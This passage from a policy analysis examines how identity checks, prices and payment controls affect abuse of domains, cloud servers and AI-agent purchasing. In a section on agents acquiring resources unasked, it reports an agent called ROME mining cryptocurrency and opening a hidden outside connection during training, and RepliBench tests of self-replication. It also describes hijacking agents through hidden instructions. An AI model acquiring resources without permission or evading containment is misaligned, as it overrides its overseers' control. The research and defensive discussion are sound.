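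Payment companies were a better target for a while. MaxiDed took most of its early revenue through WebMoney, an online payment service, and gradually stopped using PayPal after payments became difficult there. By the time the police arrived, however, Bitcoin was about to overtake WebMoney, and MaxiDed had added eight more cryptocurrencies.

The merchants were more concentrated, with two of them offering 89% of the abuse-friendly packages and making 70% of the sales. Stopping those two would have hurt MaxiDed badly, but Noroozian and colleagues could identify them only from the seized records. The hosts could not have known that one customer was also renting from 275 other companies.

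Noroozian and colleagues suggest that higher costs might have put MaxiDed out of business. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and kept about $280,000, before paying for staff and offices. That profit is roughly $20 per server order, so a check that added $20 to MaxiDed's costs for each order would have wiped it out, unless customers had paid more.

But MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that made $4.4 million and was a major distributor of child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented servers through MaxiDed and left about $400,000 in bills unpaid. MaxiDed lost more than that in its last two years, so it would have lost money even if DepFile had paid. The owners kept MaxiDed open, probably because it supplied DepFile with cheap servers that were hard to trace to them. Thin profits are therefore weaker evidence of a choke point than they first appear.

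Closing MaxiDed did stop its own sales, but the merchants could take their offers to another marketplace.

### FUNNULL at Amazon and Microsoft

FUNNULL is a content delivery network, a service that passes a website's traffic through servers close to its visitors. Its customers included investment sites used in "pig butchering", a fraud in which a stranger befriends the victim online and persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. In autumn 2024 the security firm Silent Push counted more than 200,000 hostnames on the network, over 95% of them generated by software.

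Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering* reports that FUNNULL had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In December 2024 the two companies supplied almost 40% of its IP addresses. Amazon and Microsoft shut most of the rented addresses down after a few days to a few weeks, but FUNNULL kept obtaining new ones.

It apparently did so through "account mules", people who open or acquire cloud accounts for someone else. Each account looked like a separate customer. FUNNULL then linked its clients' domains to the new addresses through a chain of intermediate domains it controlled, so it could replace an address without changing the scam site's settings.

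The sources disagree about whether FUNNULL paid for its IP addresses. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* describes it as buying addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and selling them to criminals. Amazon told Silent Push that the accounts were fraudulent, and that it was never paid for them and lost money as a result. Both could be right, because FUNNULL also used many Asian hosts and may have paid those. If Amazon is right, though, FUNNULL needed only a new account to get an Amazon address, just as the miners who left their cloud bills unpaid needed only a new account to get computing power.

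Silent Push argues that the cloud companies could have done more, since anyone could follow FUNNULL's chain of domains and list the addresses at its end. Amazon replied that it was already suspending the accounts when it learned of the research, and that Silent Push had not reported its findings through the usual channel. Amazon's financial losses gave it a good reason to act. But Amazon said it had suspended these accounts repeatedly, and Silent Push's Zach Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) he was surprised that Amazon had not connected them to a single network.

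American cloud addresses, like free subdomains, attract scammers because blocking them also blocks honest sites. Richard Hummel of the security firm NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that one address can host thousands of domains. He also doubted that faster takedowns would solve the problem, since an hour online can be enough.

### What the sanctions changed

On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on FUNNULL and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. It linked FUNNULL to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI, and to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims, an average of over $150,000 each. The sanctions generally prohibit Americans and American companies from doing business with FUNNULL. A company that violates them can face a civil penalty even if it did not know who its customer was.

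The cloud companies had mixed success in removing FUNNULL. On the day of the announcement, Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that Silent Push no longer saw any Microsoft addresses on the network but still saw Amazon ones, including a server that seemed to date from 2023. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* found Liu still posting from a personal Facebook account in June, weeks after the sanctions.

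FUNNULL also kept registering domains. Interisle Consulting Group examined .loan, where FUNNULL appears to have registered at least 100,000 names, mostly strings of digits. It bought thousands more after the sanctions, including large sets from American registrars. It also bought more .pink domains, some of them through American registrars.

By September 2025, registrars and the registry had removed only 3,156 of the 19,419 blocklisted .pink domains, or 16%. Interisle had found another 8,795 closely linked to these, and all of them were still in place. These figures include some domains that belonged to other criminals. If FUNNULL's losses were typical, it lost about one .pink domain in nine, which would raise the cost of a working $1 domain to about $1.13. In .loan and .gift, 7% and 9% of the blocklisted domains were gone, but none of the linked ones were.

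FUNNULL had made its domains harder to link by splitting its orders among registrars. On 28 September 2024, for example, it used three registrars to register the names from 00044.pink to 00099.pink. But the FBI published more than 332,000 of FUNNULL's domains along with the sanctions, so each registrar could have looked up which of its accounts had bought them and what else those accounts owned. Interisle had no access to customer records, so it is unclear whether the registrars failed to look or FUNNULL had moved to new accounts under other names.

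By 2026 the wider scam network, which Silent Push calls Triad Nexus, had turned to front companies and was still using major cloud providers, according to Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions* adds that the network had expanded into Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. Silent Push (2026) discusses a block on visitors from the United States. The sanctions may therefore have protected some Americans but shifted harm to people elsewhere. Without figures on victims before and after the sanctions, it is impossible to say whether the total harm fell.

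### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have addressed part of this problem. It would have required American cloud providers to have a "Customer Identification Program" that collected enough information to tell whether each potential customer was American or foreign, and verified the identity of the foreign ones. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed their own programs, and the American provider would have been responsible for making sure they had them.

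The proposal would also have required providers to report any transaction they knew of that might allow a foreigner to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, according to KrebsOnSecurity's summary of an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Crowell & Moring described the international data collection as unprecedented in cloud computing. It also reported concern that American providers would lose business, because US allies had not announced similar rules. Donald Trump had ordered the proposal's identity checks the day before he left office in January 2021. The AI reporting came from a later order by Joe Biden, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. At the end of that month, KrebsOnSecurity wrote that it was unclear whether the new administration would go ahead with the requirements.

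The rule would probably have made FUNNULL's accounts more expensive, but not by enough to matter. If each of its roughly 1,400 Amazon and Microsoft addresses had required a separate synthetic identity, at the $200 price Fadilpašić reported, the total would have been $280,000, less than twice the average American victim's loss. FUNNULL's clients could easily have paid that. They could also have used stolen American identities, since the rule targeted foreigners.

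The same check would have been a much bigger expense for MaxiDed's customers, because a $200 identity would have more than doubled the first month's price of a typical abuse-friendly server. Many of these customers were only sharing files or posting spam. As with domain prices, an identity check works best against abuse that earns little per server.

An American rule would also have missed many of MaxiDed's servers. Moldova had the largest number of its abuse-friendly servers, followed by Russia and then the United States. Honest foreign customers could also have switched to providers in other countries, as the industry complained.

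However, moving criminals off the big American clouds could be useful even if they all found another host. Silent Push argues that companies can block a disreputable host much more easily than they can block Amazon. Amazon disputes this and says its addresses are no harder to block than any others. That may be technically true, but blocking Amazon's addresses probably cuts off more honest sites, since, as Hummel points out, they can share an address with criminal ones.

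The cost of checking customers would fall most heavily on small resellers. A large cloud company can spread the cost of an identity system over millions of accounts, but a one-person business that runs on $15-a-month software cannot. Some honest resellers would probably close or pass the work to a larger company. Their customers would also face the privacy problems already seen with domain registration.

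### Identity checks for AI computing

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for identity checks on AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government require providers to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases. One aim was to close a gap in export controls, since a foreign company barred from buying advanced chips may still be able to rent them. Renting also gives a government more control than a sale, because the provider can cut off access at any time.

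Heim, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that providers should also secure AI systems, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules.

The case for identity checks is stronger for training leading AI models than for ordinary hosting. MaxiDed's merchants could choose from hundreds of hosts because almost any server met their needs. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months. Few companies can supply that much computing power, and it costs far too much to charge to a stolen card. Checking only customers above a threshold would also exempt the small customers who account for much of the burden of universal checks.

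A shell company is a more serious problem. A government or a wealthy firm could set one up with real directors, a real bank account and enough money to pay in advance. The company would pass a check of its own identity, so the provider would have to find out who owned it and who would use the chips. Triad Nexus reportedly already uses front companies, and the buyer of a large training run would have far more money to spend on a convincing one.

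Customers could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting orders among several providers. This is difficult for training, because the chips must exchange large amounts of data quickly and work best in one place. It is much easier for someone who only wants to run many copies of a finished model, since the copies can work independently. A high threshold is therefore better for identifying who is training a powerful model than who is misusing one. Lowering it enough to catch misuse would bring back the costs to small firms and the long list of alternative suppliers.

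### Who checks the next buyer?

If all 394 of MaxiDed's hosts had verified their customers perfectly, they would have learned the merchants' names but not those of the 6,782 people who paid for servers. The merchants' names could still have been useful if the hosts had compared records, because they could have noticed that one merchant was renting from 276 companies and stopped selling to him. But no host could have seen this from its own records, and the merchant could have hired other people to open accounts.

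An identity check covers only the first buyer unless each reseller must also verify its own customers. The reseller must keep records that the host can demand to see, and lose its supply if they turn out to be false. The Commerce Department's proposal would have applied this principle to foreign resellers. This is reasonable for a reseller with an honest business, because losing its supplier would cost more than it could earn from a few criminals. But MaxiDed's merchants would have had every reason to falsify the records, and an account mule paid to open one account loses almost nothing when the cloud company closes it.

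## How AI agents buy domains and servers today

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol that lets an AI agent order domains and hosting with little human involvement. Cloudflare relies on Stripe to identify the person or organization the agent acts for, but a new Stripe account with a new card appears to be enough. Some other routes require even less identification.

### How an agent orders a domain

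The protocol works through Stripe Projects, a service that developers and their agents control with typed commands. A user signs in to Stripe, starts a project and asks the agent to build a site on a new domain. Cloudflare describes three parts to what follows:

1. **Discovery:** the agent requests a catalogue of services in a format that software can read, then picks what the job needs. The user doesn't have to know which companies sell domains or hosting.
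2. **Authorisation:** Stripe attests to the user's identity, meaning that Cloudflare accepts Stripe's word for who has signed in. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one automatically. If it already has one, the user has to grant access to it. The agent then gets a key for placing orders.
3. **Payment:** Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with any one provider.

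InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that a person takes: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. It found nothing comparable at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose cloud services all required a person to open the account.

Stripe offers an option that accepts a provider's terms without showing a prompt, and lists it among the settings for scripts and agents. The user may never see the terms but is still legally bound by them.

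The catalogue now covers more than 60 providers. Four sell domains, and others sell hosting, email and phone services. Stripe instructs coding agents to check the catalogue first and not to send users to sign up by hand for services listed there.

### What Stripe knows about the user

Stripe's guide to Projects describes no identity check beyond signing in. In its terms for the service, Stripe (2026) requires users to give accurate information and says it "may" verify their identity. Stripe could be screening accounts without announcing it, but it does not promise suppliers in the terms that it has done so. A free plan does not require a card, because according to Stripe's *projects billing*, users need to add a payment method only before they take a paid plan.

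The supplier may receive the user's name, email address, Stripe account identifier and payment token. Stripe's terms also let it share a phone number, a billing address and the last four digits of a card. If the user invented the name, the account identifier is probably the most useful of these, because the supplier can refuse to deal with that Stripe account again.

Buying through Stripe could make abusers easier to exclude than they were at GitLab, which at first could not tell when one card had validated many accounts. Stripe handles the payments, so it should be able to recognise a card that several accounts share. Its terms exclude anyone it has previously suspended, and a ban would cut an abuser off from the whole catalogue, which no single registrar can do. But a ban would work only if suppliers reported abuse to Stripe and Stripe acted on the reports, and the abuser could still return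 with a new identity and card.

Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol. For example, a company that makes a coding agent can send Cloudflare a single request to open an account for one of its users. Cloudflare then knows only as much about the customer as that company does. If Cloudflare accepts a platform that lets anyone sign up with a throwaway email address, that platform's attestation is weak, like a phone check that accepts cheap foreign numbers. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to contact it, so it can presumably turn some away.

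Stripe is also testing a version for other platforms that asks users for more information. *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, written for a private preview in November 2026, says users might have to give their legal name and date of birth and confirm their email address with a one-time code. It warns that a contact email alone does not establish who owns an account, yet gives a verified email address as an example of the "KYC information" that a supplier may demand. A verified email address is about as much as Europe's NIS2 directive requires of registrars.

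The preview puts more weight on human approval. Platforms must get fresh permission from an authorised user before they create or change a resource, and they must not let a coding agent call the interface directly. For paid orders, they should record the price, the terms, the spending limit and who approved them. In a dispute, this record would help establish whether the person or the agent had decided to buy.

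Stripe's terms for Projects make the user responsible for everything the agent buys, even if the user never authorised the purchase or the agent misunderstood its instructions. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. Users also declare that they are acting as professionals, not consumers, which may leave them with less legal protection when an agent buys the wrong thing.

These rules give an honest user good reason to supervise the agent, but they do much less to deter someone using a stolen card. The supplier is the legal seller, so it would probably bear the loss when the cardholder's bank reversed the payment.

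### What the $100 limit can and cannot do

Cloudflare presents the spending limit as an answer to users who worry that an agent will buy dozens of domains. It works reasonably well for that purpose but only weakly limits deliberate abuse.

The limit applies to each provider separately, so in Stripe's example, a user with a $100 limit and three providers could be charged $300 in total. With more than 60 providers, the default limit would allow over $6,000 a month. The default may vary, since Kernel, which rents web browsers for agents, tells its customers that it is often $50.

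A user can also raise the limit with one command. Agents use the same commands as their users, and this one can run without prompts, so an agent may be able to raise its own limit. Stripe's preview for other platforms prevents this by requiring new approval for each increase.

Criminals could get around the limit by opening more accounts. The buyer of the 10,848 .bond names in November 2025 would have spent about $8,100, which would have required 82 accounts with a limit of $100 per account. Opening them at $2 each would have added $164, or 2%, to the bill. Spreading the orders over four domain sellers would have cut the number of accounts to 21, and FUNNULL already split its orders among registrars.

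### An hour online without an account

Cloudflare's temporary accounts, introduced in June 2026, contain no information about the principal unless someone claims them. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* describes the safeguards the company uses instead. Before opening an account, the agent's computer must complete a small calculation, known as a proof of work. Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can open accounts and runs other abuse checks that it doesn't specify. The account can hold up to 1,000 files and a small database, but the agent cannot use it to buy a domain, so the site gets an address under workers.dev.

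The calculation runs automatically and takes a few seconds of computing, which costs far less than a cent, so the limit on new accounts is probably the more important safeguard. How well that limit works depends on whether Cloudflare can tell that many requests come from the same person.

Cloudflare removed sign-up partly for commercial reasons. An agent working in the background has no user present to click through a form, and Cloudflare points out that an agent that gets stuck may deploy its site elsewhere.

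In July 2026 Cloudflare extended the idea to people with Drop, a page where anyone can upload a folder and have a website within seconds. PhishFort's *How Cloudflare Drop Turned Trusted CDNs Into Phishing Hosts* warns that it will attract phishers. PhishFort, which sells phishing takedowns, cites a 104% rise in phishing on Cloudflare's Workers service and a 198% rise on Pages, but both figures predate Drop, so they don't measure the effect of removing sign-up.

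The 60-minute expiry is a stronger safeguard than it may seem because, going by Lee and colleagues' data, it removes sites faster than most takedowns do. A phisher would need about 21 temporary sites to cover the 21 hours of an average phishing campaign, and the links already sent out would stop working each time a site expired.

However, phishing campaigns often run for hours before detection, so many temporary phishing sites would disappear before anyone noticed. This would limit the victims per site but leave less evidence linking one site to the next. A phisher could also keep the site by claiming the account through an ordinary sign-up.

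### Paying with stablecoins or cards

Agents can also pay for some services without opening an account with the seller. The x402 payment method lets software pay for a single use of a service in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Cloudflare plans to give agents virtual wallets for these payments, with a spending limit set by the owner.

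Fortune (2026) reports that users fund these wallets by bank transfer. Cloudflare also offers each user a permanent web address that agents can present to merchants as identification, though the user can remain pseudonymous. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a system that lets sellers charge an agent a small fee for each request. At the end of September, the system was in a closed test for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States.

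Like the deposits discussed earlier, this kind of payment prevents unpaid bills but does little to stop customers who profit by harming other people. The seller also may not know who its customers are.

Investigators might still be able to trace a purchase to a person, because a bank transfer into a Cloudflare wallet leaves a record of who funded it, even if the agent never gives the merchant a name. A wallet funded with other cryptocurrency may leave no such record, so accountability depends on how the money entered the wallet, not on the x402 payment protocol.

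Card networks start with more information about who is paying, because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity. According to PPC Land (2026), Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 on cryptographic methods for authenticating agents that make purchases, and Mastercard has its own programme, Agent Pay. Authentication can help a merchant distinguish a recognised agent from unknown software, but the merchant still can't tell from it whether the cardholder plans to use a new domain for phishing.

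The routes differ in how much identity lies behind an order and in what limits the agent:

| Route | Identity behind the order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare temporary account | None until someone claims it | 60 minutes, no domains |
| Stripe Projects, free plan | A signed-in Stripe account | The supplier's limits on free plans |
| Stripe Projects, paid plan | A Stripe account and a payment method | $100 a month per provider by default |
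| Stripe's preview for other platforms | May include legal name and date of birth | A person approves each order |
| x402 from a Cloudflare wallet | A bank transfer, but the seller may see only a pseudonym | A maximum set by the owner |

### Agents that acquire resources without permission

All of these routes are meant for an agent that somebody has asked to buy something. AI safety researchers also worry about agents that acquire computing power without being asked. Computing power and money are useful for almost any goal, so an agent might seek them even if its goal has nothing to do with either.

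RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, measured the skills a model would need to copy itself onto new computers. Some of its 86 tasks, which were grouped into 20 families, involved obtaining money or computing power. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could set up machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks.

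In those scores, a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt will solve about half the tasks. This is a reasonable measure if a failed sign-up has no consequences and the agent can try again. The success rate for a single attempt would be more relevant when a supplier recognises and blocks repeated attempts.

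Later results suggest that models improved quickly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports fast increases in self-replication capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a success rate of over 40% on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so RepliBench's finding that models struggled with identity checks is poor evidence about what current ones can do.

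The evidence on self-replication is also thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Only two covered autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted, so the review rated the evidence "speculative", a judgment of its quality rather than of how likely replication is. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and found no highly realistic studies. Such studies will be hard to run, because the most realistic way to test whether an agent can deceive a cloud company would be to let it try to deceive one.

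*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a newer test of whether an agent copies itself when it has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly scales it down. The test covers what an agent does with computers it can already reach, and gives little information about whether it could buy more.

The best-known incident also involved computers that the agent already had. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency while researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training it. It also opened a hidden connection from its closed environment to an outside computer. Nobody had instructed it to do either. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that this set off alarms and that ROME was stopped.

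Security monitoring caught ROME. A cloud company's sign-up checks would have made no difference, because ROME did not have to open an account or pay anyone. The incident is still relevant to suppliers because it happened during ordinary training rather than in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If an agent with a spending account did something similar, the supplier would see an order from a paying customer with a good record.

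### When the principal is honest

The spammers, phishers and miners in the earlier cases intended to abuse what they obtained. An agent can cause harm even when its principal is honest, if it makes a mistake or someone hijacks it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

In Cloudflare's own demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club but the agent chose superseal.cc, according to a commenter quoted by InfoQ. A $100 spending limit does not prevent this kind of error, because one wrong domain costs far less.

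A limit is more useful against repeated purchases. InfoQ also cites the developer Patrick Hughes, who imagines an agent that keeps retrying a failed request and spends $400 overnight on a $5 task. If all the charges came from one provider, Stripe's default limit would stop them at $100. Hughes recommends giving each purchase a unique key, so that a supplier can recognise a repeated request and charge for it only once. Stripe's preview for other platforms does not yet support these keys, and Stripe tells those platforms to check what happened to an order before sending it again.

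Hijacking is more serious, and an attacker could hijack an agent through text in the catalogue, for example. Stripe warns platforms to treat suppliers' descriptions and terms as untrusted, and not to let this text override an agent's instructions or bypass approval. The warning is sensible because Stripe states in its own terms that it does not audit the security of the services offered.

A hijacked agent makes it harder to hold the right person responsible. The supplier can trace the order to a real principal, who has to pay under Stripe's terms, but punishing that person doesn't deter the hijacker. Checks on new customers don't help either if the principal has been a customer for years. Restrictions on trusted accounts could therefore matter more for agents than they did for human buyers.

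The principal also needs a quick way to stop the agent. Stripe's guide for platforms warns that removing a service or disconnecting a supplier may not cancel the credentials the supplier issued. Someone who discovers a hijacked agent may have to contact each supplier separately while the hijacker is still using the accounts.

### When sign-up takes no labour

The cost of a new account, *a* in the earlier formula, includes the time spent filling in forms and confirming details. Agents nearly eliminate that time. Large criminal operations such as PurpleUrchin had already done much the same with ordinary scripts, so agents may change little for them.

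The bigger change is probably for less skilled criminals and smaller suppliers. Someone has to write a script for each form and repair it when the form changes, which is hardly worth doing for a small web host with few free accounts to exploit. An agent can fill in an unfamiliar form, so small hosts may lose the protection that obscurity gave them.

Suppose an account costs $2 to create, of which $1.50 is labour and 50 cents pays for a phone number and an email address. If an agent can do the work for five cents, the account costs 55 cents. A quota of five domains per account then adds 11 cents to the price of each domain instead of 40. To make up the difference, the registrar would have to cut the quota to one domain, which would also affect many honest customers.

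Agents don't reduce the price of things that someone else has to supply, such as Japanese phone numbers and synthetic identities. A provider that wants to keep accounts expensive therefore has to require something scarce, because a longer form or another confirmation email will add almost nothing to an attacker's costs.

These services save honest users the same labour, which is why Stripe and Cloudflare built them. Bringing back the tedious steps would return that work to honest users but do little to stop the criminals who automated those steps years ago.

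## Which checks reduced abuse and which only moved it

None of the checks described so far clearly reduced abuse overall. Researchers tracked total abuse in only two cases, China's .cn rules and Freenom's closure, and it stayed about the same in both. The best evidence that a check can do more comes from card payments. Spammers selling counterfeit software could replace a domain in minutes, but few banks would take their business, and a campaign of complaints to the card networks left many of the spammers unable to charge customers.

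| Resource | Check | Local effect | Total abuse | Where abuse went | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .cn domains | Higher price, paper documents | Spammers nearly stopped buying | Unchanged | .ru domains | Strong: before-and-after, with purchase dates |
| Pharmacy domains at eNom | Suspension after sale | Two thirds suspended | Not measured | Partly to another registrar | Moderate: before-and-after |
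| .dk web shops | Identity checks, including on existing customers | Nearly all suspected scam shops gone | Not measured | Unknown | Moderate: the registry's own before-and-after counts |
| Freenom's free domains | End of registrations | Phishing nearly disappeared | About the same a year later | Probably cheap paid domains, some free hosting | Before-and-after: strong locally, weak on where phishers went |
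| Domains at 31 registrars | Registration restrictions | Fewer malicious domains | Not measured | Not measured | Fairly weak: regression |
| Free computing at GitLab | Payment card | Mining eased, then rose again | Not measured | Stayed, with reused cards | Weak: company statement |
| Google accounts | Limits on cheap phone numbers | Black-market price recovered | Not measured | Other phone numbers | Moderate: market prices |
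| FUNNULL's servers and domains | US sanctions | Mixed | Not measured | Front companies, other countries | Weak: outside observation |
| Card payments for counterfeit software | Complaints to card networks | Many sellers closed or lost their banks | Not measured | A few new banks | Moderate: test purchases before and after |
| Card payments for online pharmacies | Complaints to card networks | Most changed banks | Not measured | Other banks | Moderate: test purchases before and after |
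| PayPal payments for attacks on websites | Account closures | One seller's revenue halved | Not measured | Bitcoin, for a minority of customers | Moderate: leaked records |

### Passing the check or going elsewhere

A check at one supplier should mostly move abuse when attackers can cheaply get the same thing elsewhere, and reduce it when they can't. Attackers can also stay and pass the check, if that costs less than leaving. As a rough illustration, which comes from none of the studies:

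**added cost = the cost of passing the check or the cost of switching, whichever is lower**

In December 2009, a spammer using .cn could either pay about $10 a name and submit documents, or buy .ru names instead. Even if CNNIC, the .cn registry, had also required fingerprints, it could have added no more to the spammer's costs than the cost of moving to .ru. GitLab's miners had little reason to leave because they could pass its check easily, using one card to validate many accounts.

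Domains and hosting are a poor test of this pattern because substitutes were plentiful in every case. Banks are a better test because a spammer who sells goods has to collect money from customers, most of whom want to pay by card.

### Three banks behind 95% of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what spammers needed at each step between sending a message and receiving a payment. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam and visited a large sample of the sites. They sorted the shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and software into 45 sales programmes. A programme typically ran the shops, took the payments and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

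The researchers then tried to make 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. The payment was authorised in 76 cases, and the card issuer's records showed which bank collected the money for the seller. Only 13 banks did so, and three of them served the shops advertised in over 95% of the spam, though their share of sales could be different. By comparison, spammers could choose from about 900 accredited registrars and thousands of hosting companies.

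A heavily used supplier is a choke point only if its customers cannot easily replace it. The Russian registrar NauNet had sold almost 40% of the spam domains, but its customers could have bought names elsewhere for under a dollar. A seller that lost its bank had to persuade another to accept a business that most banks refuse. Levchenko and colleagues could not find any provider that would open a working account in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

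Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and the seller may never get it back if the account closes (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). A seller taking in $500,000 a month, with money held for 180 days, would have about $300,000 at risk, enough to buy 300,000 domains at $1 each.

### What happened when brands complained

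In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began to use those rules. A brand owner would buy its own product from a suspicious shop and report the purchase to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act. A bank that kept serving such sellers risked fines and, eventually, losing the right to offer card payments to merchants.

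Unlike the checks in the other cases, this rule covered every bank in the Visa network, so a seller who left one bank could only move to another with the same obligations. Spammers who left .cn could buy domains from a registry with looser rules.

McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes over two years, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. The table shows what happened to their next order after a seller stopped collecting payments through a particular account.

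| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, sellers were much more likely to leave their bank. Most pharmacies found another bank, and they were no more likely to stop taking orders than pharmacies that had lost an account without a complaint. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, although this is based on only six accounts out of 16.

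The figures may understate closures because they count accounts rather than programmes. A programme that replaced two banks and closed after losing a third would count as two moves and one stop. But a failed order does not prove that a seller had closed, since some sellers had learned to recognise undercover buyers and refuse their orders.

Other evidence suggests that the software business was in serious trouble. In late November 2011 one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that the programme was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every such programme had closed. That was an exaggeration. McCoy and colleagues found two that kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products.

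The pharmacies probably did better because they faced less consistent pressure. One large software company had pursued all the counterfeit-software programmes and each new account they opened, while complaints covered only part of the larger and more profitable drug trade. Pharmacies also disguised their payments. In 2010 nearly 90% of their transactions carried the correct category code for drugs, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried codes for other goods, such as cosmetics or groceries.

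Even so, changing banks was expensive. A seller lost sales while it looked for a new bank and often forfeited the money the old one was holding, which in many cases could exceed $1 million. The brand owner's test purchase cost a few tens of dollars.

The complaints seem to have reduced one trade across the whole card system, but nobody measured whether total spam fell. Spammers worked on commission, so they could advertise something else when one kind of seller closed. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) cites a search-engine spammer who switched products as market conditions changed. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that much spam did not directly sell goods, so pressure on sellers' banks would not affect it.

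### Did Bitcoin give sellers a way out?

Cryptocurrency lets a seller collect money without a bank, so it could have ended the shortage of substitutes. Some software sellers had tried Bitcoin by 2012, but McCoy and colleagues reported that they had no success. The best later evidence comes from "booters", services that charge a fee to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic.

Researchers posed as customers to find the PayPal accounts that booters used, and PayPal closed them. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that the average account then lasted about 3.5 days. Some booters went out of business, while more than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin and ended up with far fewer active customers.

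Someone hacked vDOS, a large booter, and its records leaked. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that it earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks, which works out at about 65 cents per attack. According to PYMNTS, its revenue peaked at more than $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted and fell to just over $20,000 by its last full month. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

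The fall in revenue is good evidence that losing PayPal hurt vDOS, but weaker evidence that attacks decreased, since some customers may have switched to a booter that still accepted PayPal. The records also end in July 2016, when far fewer people had used cryptocurrency. If customers stayed away mainly because Bitcoin was unfamiliar, cutting off PayPal would probably achieve less today.

Payment controls also depend on the payer having a choice. Someone buying cheap pills can give up if the shop accepts only Bitcoin, but a ransomware victim who pays has to use whatever form of payment the attacker demands. A phisher who empties a victim's account doesn't need a merchant account, so the success against counterfeit software gives little reason to expect that pressure on sellers' banks would reduce phishing.

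Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, a review of cybercrime trends, reports that fake antivirus fraud had almost disappeared while technical-support scams were growing very rapidly. Fake antivirus sellers had relied on card payments, so their decline is consistent with payment pressure having worked. But Clayton gives no cause, and both frauds exploit the fear of an infected computer, so some of the same criminals may have switched from one to the other.

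### Why price mattered in China but not in INFERMAL

Spammers abandoned .cn when its domains became expensive, and phishers registered Freenom's free domains in large numbers. But in the INFERMAL study's second model, price did not distinguish phishers from honest buyers.

The results differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues observed where spammers bought their domain names. A buyer will usually take the cheaper of two similar names, even if they would pay ten times as much if there were no alternative. Nosyk and colleagues compared phishers with honest customers, who also like low prices.

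The attacker's revenue per domain probably explains much of the rest. Suppose a spam domain earns $5 before it reaches a blocklist, and a phishing domain earns $500. If the price of every domain rose from $1 to $10, the spammer's $4 profit would become a $5 loss, while the phisher's profit would fall from $499 to $490. The phisher would still choose a $1 domain if one were available. Low prices can therefore attract phishers to a supplier even though raising prices everywhere would not stop them.

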